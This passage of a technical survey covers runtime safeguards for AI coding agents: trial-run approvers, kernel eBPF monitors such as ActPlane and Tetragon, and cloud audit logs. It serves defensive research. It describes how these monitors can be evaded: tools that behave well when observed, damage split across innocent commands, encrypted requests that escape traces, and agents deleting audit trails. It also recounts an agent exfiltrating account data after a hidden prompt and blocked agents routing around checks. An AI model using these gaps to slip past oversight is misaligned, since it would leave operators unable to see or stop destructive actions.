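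Some of Caper's advantage on the hidden-harm tasks comes from their design. The twins differ only in code that the other approvers didn't receive, so those approvers had little chance of telling them apart. The benchmark therefore demonstrates the problem well but is a poor guide to how often it occurs. SABER wasn't built for Caper, but the team revised its scoring after finding false positives. With the original scoring, Caper's rate was 9.0% and the others' were between 16.0% and 23.4%, so the ranking doesn't depend on the revision.

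Caper's SABER results are weaker for the harms closest to infrastructure. On tasks that threatened to destroy data, its rate was 14.3%, slightly above auto mode's 13.0%. On file destruction, its rate was 10.6%, compared with 8.5% for a checker with fixed rules. Caper's lead comes largely from tasks involving code tampering and information leaks. The rates cover only tasks with a final verdict for every system. Judging from the published percentages, these were about 580 of the 682 tasks, and only 47 of the 84 on file destruction.

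Caper also lowered the share of SABER tasks that the agent completed safely, from 57.4% without any approval to 48.6%. The agent declined or stopped to ask more often. On the hidden-harm tasks, however, safe completion rose from 17.6% to 60.8%, because a blocked agent often found another way to do the task. In one task, a compiled deployment tool replaced the source file `app.js` with a comment. Caper undid this and gave the reason, and the agent then copied the files to the staging folder itself. In the database migration mentioned earlier, the report showed the database file shrinking from 32 KB to 20 KB. After the block, the agent made a backup and ran only the migration script.

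The delay was small. The approver took about 3.2 seconds to decide, roughly the same as without a report. The snapshot and tracing added about half a second to an allowed command and about 1.5 seconds to a blocked one, including the time to restore the snapshot.

### What the report contributes

The team repeated the hidden-harm tests with parts of Caper removed. Without the effects report, the same approver let harm through in 17.6% of the tasks and blocked 61.8% of the safe twins, because it treated any unfamiliar script as suspect. With the report, harm fell to 7.8% and false blocks to 1.0%.

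Predicting the effects was a poor substitute for observing them. When a model read the command and the files it referred to and predicted what would happen, harm fell further, to 3.9%, but the approver still blocked 61.8% of the twins, including every compiled program. An approver has to be cautious when it can't be sure that a prediction is right.

When the report left out the changed lines, harmful overwrites rose from 3 to 10, because it then showed only that a file's size was different. Deletions hardly changed, since they are obvious without that detail. With a weaker model as the approver, the report cut false blocks from 53.9% to 4.9%. But harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%, since a clear account of a deletion doesn't help an approver that can't judge whether the task called for it.

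An approver that received only the command and the report let through 1.0% of the harm, less than the version that also received the conversation. The conversation may have made some harmful effects seem justified. But these tasks all involved damage that no user would want. In practice, an approver needs to know the task, because a deletion looks the same in a report whether or not the user requested it.

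Caper observes only one run. A malicious tool could detect that it is being observed and behave well, wait until a certain date, or spread the damage over several commands that each look harmless. Neither benchmark included an attacker who adapts in this way. Caper's approver, like Claude Code's classifier, doesn't review the agent's direct edits to project files.

### YoloFS: leaving the decision to the agent and the user

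YoloFS, from April 2026, records the same kind of file changes but has no separate approver. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) starts from 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In 68% of the reports that mention the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened. In 40% of the reports that mention recovery, the owner permanently lost at least some of the data. The team concluded that users and agents need better information about a command's effects and a way to reverse them.

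YoloFS is a file system that stages an agent's changes, keeping them in a separate layer and leaving the original files unchanged until the user commits the changes. After each command, the agent receives a summary and can return to an earlier snapshot. The user reviews the accumulated changes at the end instead of approving each command.

In the team's own test on 11 tasks with hidden damage, agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8. In the other 3, the agents thought the changes fit the task, but the changes stayed in the separate layer, where the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as without YoloFS and needed less attention from the user.

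The Caper paper reports less favourable results. On the 102 hidden-harm tasks, agents with YoloFS reversed changes in 66, and only 3 of those ended in harm. In the other 36 tasks the agent reversed nothing, and 33 ended in harm, which brings the overall rate to 35.3%. An agent may not be the best judge of a command it has just proposed. However, the paper tested a rebuilt version of the part of YoloFS that the agent uses, and counted the changes that the agent would have handed to the user. A careful user might still have rejected some of them. The figure measures how well agents correct themselves, and the final loss depends on whether people read a long list of changes more attentively than permission prompts.

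### Why a snapshot can't undo a remote change

Restoring a container reverts its files but, like deleting the container, doesn't undo any API calls. A rollback can also cause harm. If Terraform creates ten servers and the system then restores the old state file, the servers keep running but Terraform no longer lists them, which is how the duplicates at DataTalks.Club arose.

This is worse in Caper because the command runs before the approver decides. With an open network, `terraform destroy` would delete production before the approver could read the report. Caper therefore disables the network, so connections fail, but the report still lists the attempts.

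The approver can learn little about the intended effect from such an attempt. In the dependency-check example, all the attempts went to the port used to look up internet addresses, so the script apparently never tried to contact its real destination. Terraform would fail in the same way before sending any deletions. The approver might learn that Terraform tried to reach the network, but it would also do that for a harmless plan. If the migration in the other example had changed an AWS database instead of a local file, there would have been no shrinking file to report.

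The paper suggests allowing approved sites such as package registries, because whatever they return stays in the container. That reasoning holds for a site that only supplies files, but not for a provider's API, which carries out the requests it receives. The paper also proposes a proxy that records each request and answers with a placeholder. This would show the approver the request, but Terraform often needs a real identifier from one response to make its next request, as one would expect from Ligatti and colleagues' email example.

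An emulated cloud could return more realistic responses than a placeholder. The operator could restore the emulator's records along with the container's files, run the command, and give the approver a list of the local and emulated cloud changes. (The section comparing the methods covers a study that combines an emulated cloud with kernel probes.) After approval, the command would have to run again against the real provider, so the operator would lose the advantage of running it exactly once. Any difference between the emulator and the provider could also affect the result.

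### Undoing changes on a live system

Once a change has reached the provider, only another request can reverse it. Yan recommends compensating transactions, an idea from database research in which a system keeps a matching reverse operation for each step. If an agent starts a server and a later check fails, the system sends the request that terminates the server. GoEx, a runtime from 2024, also relies on undoing actions, as well as on confining the damage. It lets actions run, and a person judges the result afterwards.

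An operation f has a perfect inverse g if g(f(s)) = s for every state s the system might be in. Infrastructure operations rarely have a perfect inverse, because s would have to include what customers and attackers did between f and g.

| Operation | Closest inverse | What stays changed |
|---|---|---|
| Start a server | Terminate it | The cost, and anything the server did while it ran |
| Change a firewall rule | Write back the old rule | Connections that people made in the meantime |
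| Stop a server | Start it again | Data on its temporary disks, and often its public address |
| Delete a database | Restore a backup into a new database | Anything written since the backup, and the outage |
| Make a file public | Make it private | Copies that strangers have downloaded |
| Send a key to an outsider | Cancel the key | Anything the outsider did with it |

Some of these inverses exist only if someone prepared for them. The system can restore an old firewall rule only if it saved the rule before the change. It can restore a database only from a backup that survives the deletion, and neither Grigorev nor Crane controlled such a backup. A harness could therefore refuse to delete a database until it has made and checked a backup in another account. This takes time and storage, but it gives a tolerable inverse to a deletion that would otherwise have none.

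The reverse operations usually have to run in the opposite order. If an agent creates a network and then a server in it, the undo must remove the server first, because AWS does not allow a network to be deleted while it is in use. Any of these operations can fail, for instance because the agent's credential allows it to create servers but not to terminate them. A failure leaves the system partway between its old and new states.

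Other people's work can also interfere. Li and colleagues describe two agents that work on the same virtual machine. Agent A is meant to remove it permanently, and agent B is meant to delete it and create a fresh one. If B deletes the machine first, A's request fails. B then creates the replacement, and A deletes it when it tries again. If A goes first, B finds the machine missing and creates a new one, which A's user didn't want. The provider's error messages don't show either agent what the other is meant to do.

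The same confusion can affect an automatic undo. Suppose a colleague removes a server because an attacker has taken control of it, and the undo then detects that the server is missing and recreates it. The undo would restore the server exactly as it was, including the weakness that let the attacker in.

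## Watching system calls in the kernel

Reversing a change on a live system is slow at best, so it is better to catch a harmful program while it runs. On a Linux machine, the kernel is a good place to watch from, because a program can't open a file, start another program or send data over a network without making a system call. This is true whether the agent typed the command, ran a script it wrote earlier or used somebody else's compiled tool. Caper also records system calls, but only during a trial that it can roll back, while the monitors in this section run on live systems.

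### From a system call to a decision

Most recent monitors use eBPF, which lets an administrator load small programs into a running Linux kernel. Older ways of adding a check were less practical. In the conference talk *Enchant Your AI and APIs with eBPF Magic*, Finneran recalls that a change to Linux itself could take years to reach users, and that a kernel module (loadable kernel code) worked only with one particular kernel.

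A mistake inside the kernel can crash the whole machine, so a component called the verifier checks each eBPF program before the kernel loads it. *Agent-Warden* (2026), a paper about tracing the files that agents use, explains that the verifier rejects a program unless it can establish, for instance, that the program won't run forever and that its memory accesses are valid.

Suppose a script opens the file `terraform.tfstate` on a machine with such a monitor.

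1. The script makes the system call `openat` with the file's name.
2. While handling the call, the kernel reaches a hook, a point at which it runs any eBPF program attached there.
3. The eBPF program collects details such as the process number, the name of the running program and the file. It may also look up earlier events in a map, a table that persists from one event to the next. If no rule concerns this event, it discards the details.
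4. A rule decides what to do. Some monitors apply the rule inside the kernel. Others put the event in a ring buffer, a queue from which an ordinary program collects it and applies the rule a moment later.
5. The kernel completes the call or returns an error to the script.

When a program outside the kernel applies the rule, the script usually doesn't wait, so it may open the file before the monitor decides. The choice of hook also limits what a monitor can do.

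| Hook | Where it runs | Can it refuse the operation? |
|---|---|---|
| Tracepoint | At a fixed place that the kernel's developers have marked | No |
| Kprobe | At almost any function in the kernel | Only at certain functions |
| Uprobe | At a function in an ordinary program or library | Normally no |
| LSM hook | At the kernel's own security checks | Yes |

Tetragon's *Hook points* notes that tracepoints stay the same across kernel versions, whereas kernel functions can change and break a kprobe. A uprobe likewise depends on the version of the program it monitors.

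Linux Security Modules (LSM), the kernel's access control framework, places hooks just before sensitive operations, such as opening a file or connecting to an address. Landlock uses these hooks too. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *LSM BPF Programs*, privileged users can attach eBPF programs to the hooks to enforce or audit a policy across the whole system. An example in eBPF Docs' *Program type BPF_PROG_TYPE_LSM* blocks a process from changing the protection on part of its own memory by returning the error `-EPERM` ("operation not permitted"). When the LSM hook for opening a file runs, the kernel has already found the file, so the program can check the file itself, which a seccomp filter can't do.

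No set of hooks covers every path by which a program can cause an effect.

### Refusing an operation and killing the process

A monitor can also kill the offending process, but this can be less effective than returning an error. Tetragon's *Enforcement* describes both methods. When Tetragon overrides a call's return value, the kernel never executes the call, but when it sends SIGKILL, the signal that ends a process, the operation may still go through. For example, data from a `write` call may reach the file even though the process dies. Tetragon's documentation recommends combining the two methods when the operation must not complete.

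The kernel acts on a signal only at safe points, normally after a system call has finished and just before the program resumes. In *Signaling from within*, Haesbaert tested the consequences for the security company Elastic, which wanted a substitute for LSM hooks on machines without them. His eBPF programs sent SIGKILL as a process made various system calls. The process died every time, but deleting, renaming and truncating a file still took effect on all the file systems he tested. Writing to a file failed on most of them, because they check for a fatal signal before starting a write, but it succeeded on Btrfs.

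His tests didn't cover network connections. Timing matters even more for those when code modifies infrastructure, because killing a process doesn't cancel a request it has already sent. Killing Terraform partway through a job may also prevent it from recording its latest changes in the state file. Refusing connections at the LSM hook avoids both problems, but it also blocks Terraform's harmless requests.

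Killing has one advantage. A process that receives an error can carry on and try something else, and a dead one can't.

### Falco, Tracee and Tetragon

Falco, Tracee and Tetragon are open-source monitors that companies already run on servers and Kubernetes clusters, though none was originally built for AI agents. Falco's kernel driver streams events to an ordinary program, which applies rules and sends alerts to a file, another program or a web address. The driver can be a kernel module or an eBPF program, according to Falco's *Kernel Events*. At PocketOS, an alert would have arrived after the volume was gone. According to iximiuz Labs' *Lesson in Kubelings*, Falco only detects and alerts, so a team that wants it to kill processes has to add another tool.

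Aqua Security's Tracee monitors the same kind of events. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) classes it with Falco as a tool that records system activity but not the conversation that led to it.

Tetragon can apply its rules inside the kernel and refuse an operation there. This policy, adapted from an example in its documentation, produces an event whenever a program other than Terraform opens a particular state file:

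```
spec:
  lsmhooks:
  - hook: "file_open"
    args:
    - index: 0
      type: "file"
    selectors:
    - matchBinaries:
      - operator: "NotIn"
        values: ["/usr/bin/terraform"]
      matchArgs:
      - index: 0
        operator: "Equal"
        values: ["/work/terraform.tfstate"]
```

The overwriting of the state file at DataTalks.Club was a local event of this kind. On a Linux machine, a policy like this would probably have reported it before anyone proposed `terraform destroy`. It would also report an agent that only read the file to answer a question, so someone would have to distinguish such reads from overwrites.

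Rules work best when they forbid something no legitimate program needs to do. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for running agents on Kubernetes, uses Tetragon to kill any process that tries to open a service-account token in a sandbox that shouldn't have one. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a proposed specification for controlling agents' actions, accepts kernel monitors as a backstop for such fixed rules on files, addresses and system calls. It doesn't let vendors claim conformance with a kernel monitor alone, because the kernel has no record of what the user asked for.

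### A trace of `terraform destroy`

Suppose an agent runs `terraform destroy -auto-approve`, and the local state file lists a production database named `orders`. An illustrative trace, cut down to the essential events, might look like this:

```
1  execve   /usr/bin/terraform destroy -auto-approve
2  openat   /work/terraform.tfstate (for reading)
3  execve   terraform-provider-aws
4  openat   /home/dev/.aws/credentials (for reading)
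5  connect  203.0.113.25, port 443
6  write    network connection, 946 bytes: 17 03 03 03 ad 8e 41 ...
7  read     network connection, 702 bytes: 17 03 03 02 b9 c0 5d ...
8  openat   /work/terraform.tfstate (for writing)
```

Terraform starts, reads its state file and launches the AWS plug-in as a separate program. The plug-in reads the developer's credentials and connects to an address at AWS. It sends a request on line 6 and receives the response on line 7. Terraform then updates the state file.

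Line 6 is the deletion. The first five bytes identify an encrypted record and give its length, and the rest is ciphertext. Before the plug-in encrypted it, the request contained something like this:

```
Action=DeleteDBInstance&DBInstanceIdentifier=orders
```

Neither the operation nor the name `orders` appears in the trace, because the plug-in encrypts the request before making the system call, so the kernel handles only the encrypted result. The address on line 5 doesn't help much either, because harmless requests go to the same address.

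A real trace would be harder to read. Terraform queries the resources in the state file before it deletes them, so lines like 6 and 7 would appear many times, and most of the requests would be harmless. A `terraform plan` on the same project would produce a similar series of encrypted exchanges.

The first line is the most useful one for a rule. A rule that refuses to start Terraform with the argument `destroy` also works when a Python script starts Terraform, which a check on the text of the agent's command would miss. But the rule doesn't stop an agent from deleting a database by removing it from the configuration and running `terraform apply`, because `apply` is an ordinary argument. It also doesn't stop a script that calls AWS directly without starting Terraform.

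The database's name passes through the kernel unencrypted in some other calls. Terraform reads the name from the state file and prints it in a progress message when it starts to delete the database. Tetragon can record the data in a `write` call, by default up to 4,096 bytes, so it could capture that message. A rule based on the message would be unreliable, because a script that deletes the database directly may print nothing. Recording what Terraform reads from the state file would be worse, because state files often contain passwords, which would end up in the monitor's records.

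The trace of the PocketOS deletion would have been more informative. If the agent put the request on curl's command line, as people usually do, the first event would have listed the operation `volumeDelete`, the volume's ID, and the secret token. A rule could have blocked that operation by name. But the ID alone wouldn't have shown that the volume belonged to production.

### Reading the traffic before encryption

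A monitor can get around encryption by attaching a uprobe to the function that encrypts the data. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier tool by some of the ActPlane researchers, attaches probes to `SSL_write` and `SSL_read`, the functions programs use to send and receive data through OpenSSL and similar encryption libraries. The probe on `SSL_write` copies the text before encryption, and the one on `SSL_read` copies it after decryption, without any change to the agent's code.

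AgentSight uses the probes to read the agent's conversation with its model. A second group of eBPF programs records system activity, such as the programs the agent starts and the files they open. AgentSight connects the two records by following the tree of processes descended from the agent, looking for events within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model's answer, and searching for file names, addresses or commands that appear both in the answer and in a system call. A second language model reads the combined record and reports anything suspicious.

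A probe on `SSL_write` would copy nothing from Terraform or its AWS plug-in. Both are Go programs, and Go has its own implementation of encrypted connections, which it normally compiles into each program and which doesn't call `SSL_write`. Zheng and colleagues name OpenSSL as an example and report no test with a Go program. An operator could attach a probe to Go's own function instead, but a uprobe needs the path to the program and the name of the function inside it, and may stop working after an update. Every version of every Terraform plug-in is a separate program, so somebody would have to keep the probes up to date.

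AgentSight would still capture the model's request to run `terraform destroy`. It would probably also capture the names of the deleted resources, because the harness sends Terraform's output back to the model, but only after AWS has carried out the deletions. Direct calls to AWS from curl or Python programs are easier to capture, since these programs commonly use OpenSSL on Linux. A probe on OpenSSL could copy a deletion request in readable form, though AgentSight's tests concentrated on the traffic between agents and models.

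The evidence that AgentSight finds problems comes from three case studies. In one, an agent was asked to build a software project whose instructions led to a web page with a hidden prompt, and the agent sent the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight condensed 521 events into 37, and the second model flagged the actions as not fitting the task. The other two cases involved an agent that kept repeating the same failing search and a team of six agents that blocked each other's work. The study doesn't report rates of false alarms or missed attacks.

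AgentSight slowed Claude Code by an average of 2.9% (range 0.4% to 4.9%) on three programming tasks, each run three times. Bao and colleagues repeated the measurement on their own machine with similar tasks, each run five times, and found a slowdown of 1.7% to 4.5%. AgentSight's low overhead is therefore better established than its ability to detect attacks.

Bao and colleagues also identified a gap in how AgentSight connects events. Suppose an agent writes a cleanup script and schedules it for 2 a.m. AgentSight wouldn't connect the script to the model's answer, because the system's scheduler starts the script, so it isn't a descendant of the agent, and hours have passed since the answer. Their own tool, AgentLoupe, attaches a label to every file the agent writes, identifying the exchange with the model that led to it. Any other process that opens the file takes on the label. AgentLoupe traced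 the origin correctly in two case studies and slowed the three tasks by 4.5% to 8.0%. Its developers haven't measured how often the labels connect unrelated events or miss real connections. The labels also exist only in one machine's kernel, so they would be lost if the agent committed a Terraform file and a build server applied it.

### ActPlane's rules

ActPlane goes further than AgentSight by enforcing rules, including rules that depend on earlier events. Most of the instructions that Zheng and colleagues found in project files needed context that a fixed rule lacks, so they let the agent translate those instructions into precise rules. A compiler turns the rules into compact tables, and an eBPF program in the kernel applies them. The following rule uses the paper's syntax with an invented case:

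```
source AGENT = exec "claude"

rule check-before-destroy:
  block exec "terraform" "destroy" if AGENT
    unless after exec "check-plan" exits 0
    since write "**/terraform.tfstate"
  because "The state file has changed. Run check-plan first."
```

The first line labels any process that runs `claude` as AGENT. The rule blocks processes with that label from running `terraform destroy` unless `check-plan` has finished successfully since the last change to the state file. `check-plan` stands for a team's own script, which lists what Terraform would delete and succeeds only if nothing on the list belongs to production.

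| Event | Would the rule allow `terraform destroy` next? |
|---|---|
| The agent starts | No |
| `check-plan` runs and exits with code 0 | Yes |
| The agent unpacks an archive that overwrites `terraform.tfstate` | No |
| `check-plan` runs again and finds production resources | No |

This is roughly the sequence in which Grigorev's agent went wrong, with the check added. The kernel can't identify production resources, but it can ensure that a program able to identify them has run since the state file changed. The rule covers only the specified form of the command, so a team would need other rules for `terraform apply` and direct calls to AWS.

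Each rule has one of three effects. `block` uses an LSM hook to refuse the operation before it happens. `kill` ends the process after the operation, which carries the risk Haesbaert measured. `notify` lets the operation go ahead and sends the agent a message, which suits reminders such as "regenerate the code after changing the schema".

Labels spread from one object to another, so a rule can follow information through several programs. If L(x) is the set of labels on x, then

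- when process P starts process Q, Q receives L(P),
- when P writes to file F, L(F) becomes L(F) ∪ L(P),
- when P reads F, L(P) becomes L(P) ∪ L(F).

A rule might label the contents of `.env` SECRET and forbid any process with that label to connect to the network. If a script copies a password from `.env` into `notes.txt` and exits, another program that opens `notes.txt` receives the label, and the kernel refuses its attempt to connect. Schneider's two-state monitor works the same way within one program, and ActPlane extends the idea to files and other processes.

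Labels ordinarily accumulate, so after a long session they can needlessly restrict harmless programs. The SECRET rule also forbids reading a credential and then connecting to AWS, which Terraform has to do. An exception for AWS's address would let Terraform work, but it would allow deletions as well as queries.

ActPlane organises its rules in domains. Each domain covers a process and its descendants, and a new domain D starts with everything its parent has:

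policy(D) = policy(parent(D)) + local(D)

An operator might forbid `terraform destroy` before the agent starts. If the agent then gives part of the work to a second agent, it can add a rule that confines the second agent to one folder, but it can't remove the operator's rule. The kernel checks each addition and rejects any that would weaken an inherited rule, including one that would create the labels needed for an exception. Only rules loaded before the agent starts count as safety guarantees, because an agent controlled by an attacker may write no useful rules for itself.

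When a rule applies, the harness passes the text after `because` to the agent. An ordinary sandbox would return only "operation not permitted", which an agent might treat as a technical fault to work around.

Zheng's team tested whether a model can write such rules by having OpenAI's GPT-5.5 translate all 607 policies in their collection that concern single events, the order of events or the flow of data. All 607 translations compiled, two of them after a correction, and each cost about three cents. A rule that compiles may still be wrong, so two other models checked all the translations and people reviewed 100. Network and cleanup operations each made up less than 1% of what the rules monitor, so the collection offers little evidence about cloud calls.

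### How well ActPlane enforced the rules

The main test used 38 of these policies from 15 projects. A model prepared five recorded sessions, or traces, for each policy, 190 in total. Two of the five complied with the policy, and the researchers chose them to resemble violations or come close to the limit. The other three broke the policy through a direct command, a script, or a file whose purpose looked innocent. The team replayed each trace and let an agent continue for up to five more steps. Another model then judged whether the outcome was correct.

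An outcome is correct if the system intervened in a violation and the agent then tried to comply, or if the system left the agent alone during a compliant trace.

| System | Correct outcomes | Violations resolved (of 114) | Compliant traces wrongly flagged (of 76) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model that reviews each tool call | 48.4% | 44 | 28 |
| Fixed patterns applied to tool calls | 45.3% | 38 | 28 |
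| FIDES, which labels data passing between tools | 48.9% | 41 | 24 |
| ActPlane without explanations | 53.7% | 27 | 1 |
| ActPlane | 75.8% | 86 | 18 |

A system that did nothing would score 40%, because it would get all 76 compliant traces right. The three systems that work on tool calls did little better. They did about as well as ActPlane on direct violations but found almost none of the violations in innocent-looking files, because the forbidden action happened inside a program that the tool call had started.

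ActPlane detected 77.2% of the violations, and the agent then complied in nearly every case. When ActPlane gave no explanations, it still detected 75.4%, but the agent complied in only 31.4% of those cases. Much of ActPlane's advantage therefore comes from telling the agent what it did wrong. This is encouraging for agents that make honest mistakes, but less relevant to an agent under an attacker's control, which has no reason to take the advice.

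Explanations also raised the number of compliant traces wrongly flagged from 1 to 18. Overly broad rules caused 17 of these. The version without explanations presumably had the same faulty rules, but the judge counted even a visible warning as an error, and a rule that only notifies has no visible effect if nobody receives the message. A false alarm rate of 18 in 76, about 24%, would be too high for everyday work. Ordinary commands should set off fewer false alarms than these deliberately difficult ones, though the study gives no figure for the difference.

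The scoring is also weak for infrastructure because a violation can count as resolved if the agent is warned after the forbidden action and then tries to fix the damage. A developer can undo a bad commit but may be unable to recover a deleted database. The 75.8% therefore measures how well ActPlane guides agents, and the share of harmful effects it prevented may be lower.

The team showed the translating model the 28 failures and let it revise its rules once, which fixed 26 of them. The team reran only those 28 traces, so the result doesn't show whether the broader rules flagged more harmless work. With a different model as agent and judge, ActPlane scored 77.4%, so the main result doesn't seem to depend on one model.

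### What the checks cost

ActPlane added 1.9% to the running time of a recorded agent session with 32 rules loaded, and 6.5% to the time needed to compile the Linux kernel. With 100 rules, the added time stayed under 8.4%. Opening a file took 13.4 microseconds instead of 0.58, which is still short compared with the seconds an agent spends at a time waiting for its model. No rule applied during any of these measurements.

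*ContractWarden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher overhead for ActPlane than ActPlane's own tests did. On workloads that did little besides open and read files, ActPlane added 33% to 61% overhead in a virtual machine and 137% to 179% on a physical machine. The paper's own system, also called ContractWarden, added 12% to 13% and 36% to 62% respectively. The workloads explain most of the difference from ActPlane's own results, since they consisted almost entirely of the operations that ActPlane slows down. Terraform spends much of its time waiting for the provider, so its slowdown would probably be closer to ActPlane's own figures.

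ContractWarden offers fewer choices than ActPlane. A person marks each protected file as allowed, denied or "no egress", which lets a program read the file but not use the network afterwards. Cui and colleagues tested ActPlane on the 19 security properties they had defined for ContractWarden. ActPlane passed 9 and failed 3. The other 7 were partial results or didn't correspond to anything in its design. They ran each ActPlane test only once and say the comparison isn't an overall ranking.

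### Effects that happen inside a service

The ActPlane paper also tests the system on 21 complete programming tasks from the OctoBench benchmark, where it raised the score for following the user's request by 9.9 points. The researchers chose these tasks from 217 because they contained requirements that the kernel could check, so the improvement wouldn't carry over to the whole benchmark.

A larger test used OpenAgentSafety, a set of 361 workplace tasks whose instructions call for something harmful, such as leaking credentials or wiping a system's configuration. Before each task, a model read the description and wrote rules against the harm it expected. Without ActPlane, agents did something unsafe in 106 tasks. ActPlane stopped the unsafe action in 78 of them (74%), but it also intervened in 16% of the tasks where the agent had behaved safely without it. The task descriptions often named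 the file or command to protect, but a request for routine infrastructure work wouldn't.

In some of the 28 tasks where ActPlane failed, the harm was in a message or a file's contents, neither of which it examines. In others, the agent uploaded a file to a service or changed a database inside the service's own container. Zheng and colleagues report that the rules for those cases named the right target, but the effect took place where ActPlane had no suitable hook. They conclude that ActPlane would need to interpret the protocols that programs use to communicate with such services. The services in that test ran in containers that the researchers controlled, but a cloud provider's database runs on machines where customers normally can't install a hook.

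## Watching logs

A provider must decrypt a request to carry it out, so the provider's log can record the operation and the resource that a system-call trace misses. The harness and the operating system also keep logs. These logs differ in what each entry contains, what they omit by default, and how easily an agent could alter them.

### Logs from the harness, the machine and the provider

A coding harness typically saves each session to a file on the user's computer. The file contains the prompts, the model's replies, the tool calls and their results. Many harnesses can also export traces through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does. A trace consists of spans. Each span records one operation, such as a model call or a tool call, with its start time, duration, outcome and the larger operation it belongs to.

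Normally only the harness records what the user asked for, so its log is the natural place to find out why a deletion happened. However, OpenTelemetry's conventions for AI systems make prompt text and tool-call arguments optional because either may contain secrets. Claude Code exports nothing to a company's monitoring system until someone turns the export on, and even then it omits prompt text by default. The harness also records the commands it passes on but not their effects, so if an agent runs `python3 cleanup.py`, the log has one entry however many databases the script deletes. The agent usually works under the user's account, so it can edit or delete the session file unless a sandbox prevents it.

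Linux's audit service can record which user started which program, with what arguments, and whether it succeeded. Most Linux distributions record logins by default, but an administrator has to add rules to record every command. The service relies on the same events as the monitors in the previous section and has the same trouble with encrypted requests. An agent with administrator rights can stop the service or edit its files, so companies often copy the entries to another machine immediately.

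*Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents* (Yang, Bhatnagar et al., 2025) compares a cloud provider's API to a layer of system calls, because Terraform, command-line tools, scripts and the web console all use it. A deletion therefore leaves the same kind of record in the provider's log whichever of these the agent used. AWS turns on its log, CloudTrail, when a customer opens an account and lets the customer view the last 90 days of activity. To keep records for longer, the customer sets up a trail, which delivers them as files to a storage bucket.

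According to AWS's *Understanding CloudTrail events*, trails record management events by default. These are operations on resources as a whole, such as creating a server or deleting a bucket. Operations on a resource's contents are data events, which a trail records only if the customer turns on that logging. AWS refuses to delete a bucket that still contains files, so an agent has to delete the files first. If it deletes ten thousand files and then the empty bucket, a default trail records only the bucket's deletion. An agent that connects to a database and drops its tables doesn't normally use the AWS API, so only the database's own log could show what happened, whatever the CloudTrail settings.

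Customers can't edit the 90-day history, but a trail's files are in an ordinary bucket, and an agent with broad permissions could delete them or the trail itself. Elastic's detection rule *AWS CloudTrail Log Deleted* searches for successful `DeleteTrail` calls, which works because CloudTrail records the call that removes the trail. AWS's *Working with CloudTrail log files* describes how to check whether anyone has changed a file since delivery. The check can't restore the original, so it's safer to keep the bucket in a separate account that the agent's credentials can't reach.

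In Kubernetes, the server that handles API requests can write an audit log whose entries give the user, the verb (such as "delete"), the object, the source address and the response code. A team that runs its own cluster gets no audit log until it supplies an audit policy, and the least detailed level leaves out the contents of requests and responses. Anyone who administers the cluster's control machines can alter the log files. A single command can also produce entries under different users. If an agent runs `kubectl delete namespace shop`, the first entry lists the agent's account, but the cluster's own controller then deletes the applications inside, and the entries for those deletions list the controller.

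### A database deletion in CloudTrail

The trace in the previous section contained an encrypted request that deleted a database called `orders`. CloudTrail's record of the same request might look like this. The example is invented, follows the format of a record that AWS publishes for the creation of a database, and leaves out the less important fields:

```
{
  "userIdentity": {
    "type": "IAMUser",
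    "userName": "deploy",
    "accessKeyId": "AKIAIOSFODNN7EXAMPLE"
  },
  "eventTime": "2026-09-14T13:05:22Z",
  "eventSource": "rds.amazonaws.com",
  "eventName": "DeleteDBInstance",
  "awsRegion": "eu-west-1",
  "sourceIPAddress": "198.51.100.7",
  "userAgent": "Terraform/1.9.0 terraform-provider-aws/5.60.0",
  "requestParameters": {
    "dBInstanceIdentifier": "orders",
    "skipFinalSnapshot": true
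  },
  "responseElements": {
    "dBInstanceIdentifier": "orders",
    "dBInstanceStatus": "deleting"
  }
}
```

| Information | Field | Content here |
|---|---|---|
| Caller | `userIdentity` | The account's user `deploy`, and the key that signed the request |
| Action | `eventSource`, `eventName` | Delete a database, in AWS's relational database service |
| Resource | `requestParameters`, `awsRegion` | The database `orders`, in Ireland |
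| Time | `eventTime` | When AWS completed the request, by its own clock |
| Source address | `sourceIPAddress` | The internet address from which the request arrived |
| Program | `userAgent` | Terraform, according to the caller |
| Result | `responseElements` | AWS accepted the request and began the deletion |

When AWS refuses a request, the log record normally contains an error code. An agent that tries several forbidden operations before it finds a permitted one therefore leaves a series of errors, which can serve as a warning.

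The `skipFinalSnapshot` setting also appears in the sample request in AWS's *DeleteDBInstance*. An investigator can learn from it that AWS made no final copy of the data before deleting it. None of this appeared in the system-call trace. CloudTrail also removes some secrets from its records. For example, asterisks replace the new database's password in the published creation record.

The record narrows but doesn't close the semantic gap, the difference between what a monitor records and what the action means to the people affected. The record doesn't show that `orders` served paying customers, or that the user had asked only to remove some duplicates. Records of reads contain even less information, because AWS fills in the response only for calls that change something. When a caller lists the company's databases, the record shows the call but not the names returned.

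### From the record back to the agent

The caller in the example is `deploy`. If a developer, a build server and two agents all use that user's key, CloudTrail records the same caller for all four. The source address may not distinguish them either, since everyone in an office usually shares one. The example record in AWS's *Audit trails*, a guide to finding out who changed a database setting, has "AWS Internal" in place of an address. The `userAgent` field suggests Terraform, but the caller's software supplies that text, and a Python script can set it to anything.

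Many companies replace permanent keys with roles, which are sets of permissions that a caller takes on for a limited time. AWS issues a temporary credential for each session, which can make the records harder to follow. In *Agentic Cloud Decoys*, Manivannan and Alharthi (2026) describe an agent that investigates activity on a decoy storage bucket. They found that grouping records by credential made one intruder with several sessions look like several intruders, while grouping by network address alone could merge unrelated people. They therefore group by identity, credential, address and resource together. Their system fully reconstructed nine of ten test scenarios, but they scored the results themselves and did not compare it with another system.

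Roles can also solve the attribution problem. When software requests a role for an agent, it can supply a session name such as `agent-7f3c`, which AWS includes in the records of the session's calls. If the harness stores the same name alongside its prompts and tool calls, an investigator can match the two logs exactly. Without a shared name, the investigator has to compare times, which is unreliable when two agents are working at once and a single Terraform command sends dozens of requests. The harness or a credential broker should choose the name, because an agent that requests its own credentials could use another agent's name. The harness also has to keep the text of its prompts, or the investigator can't trace a call to a particular prompt.

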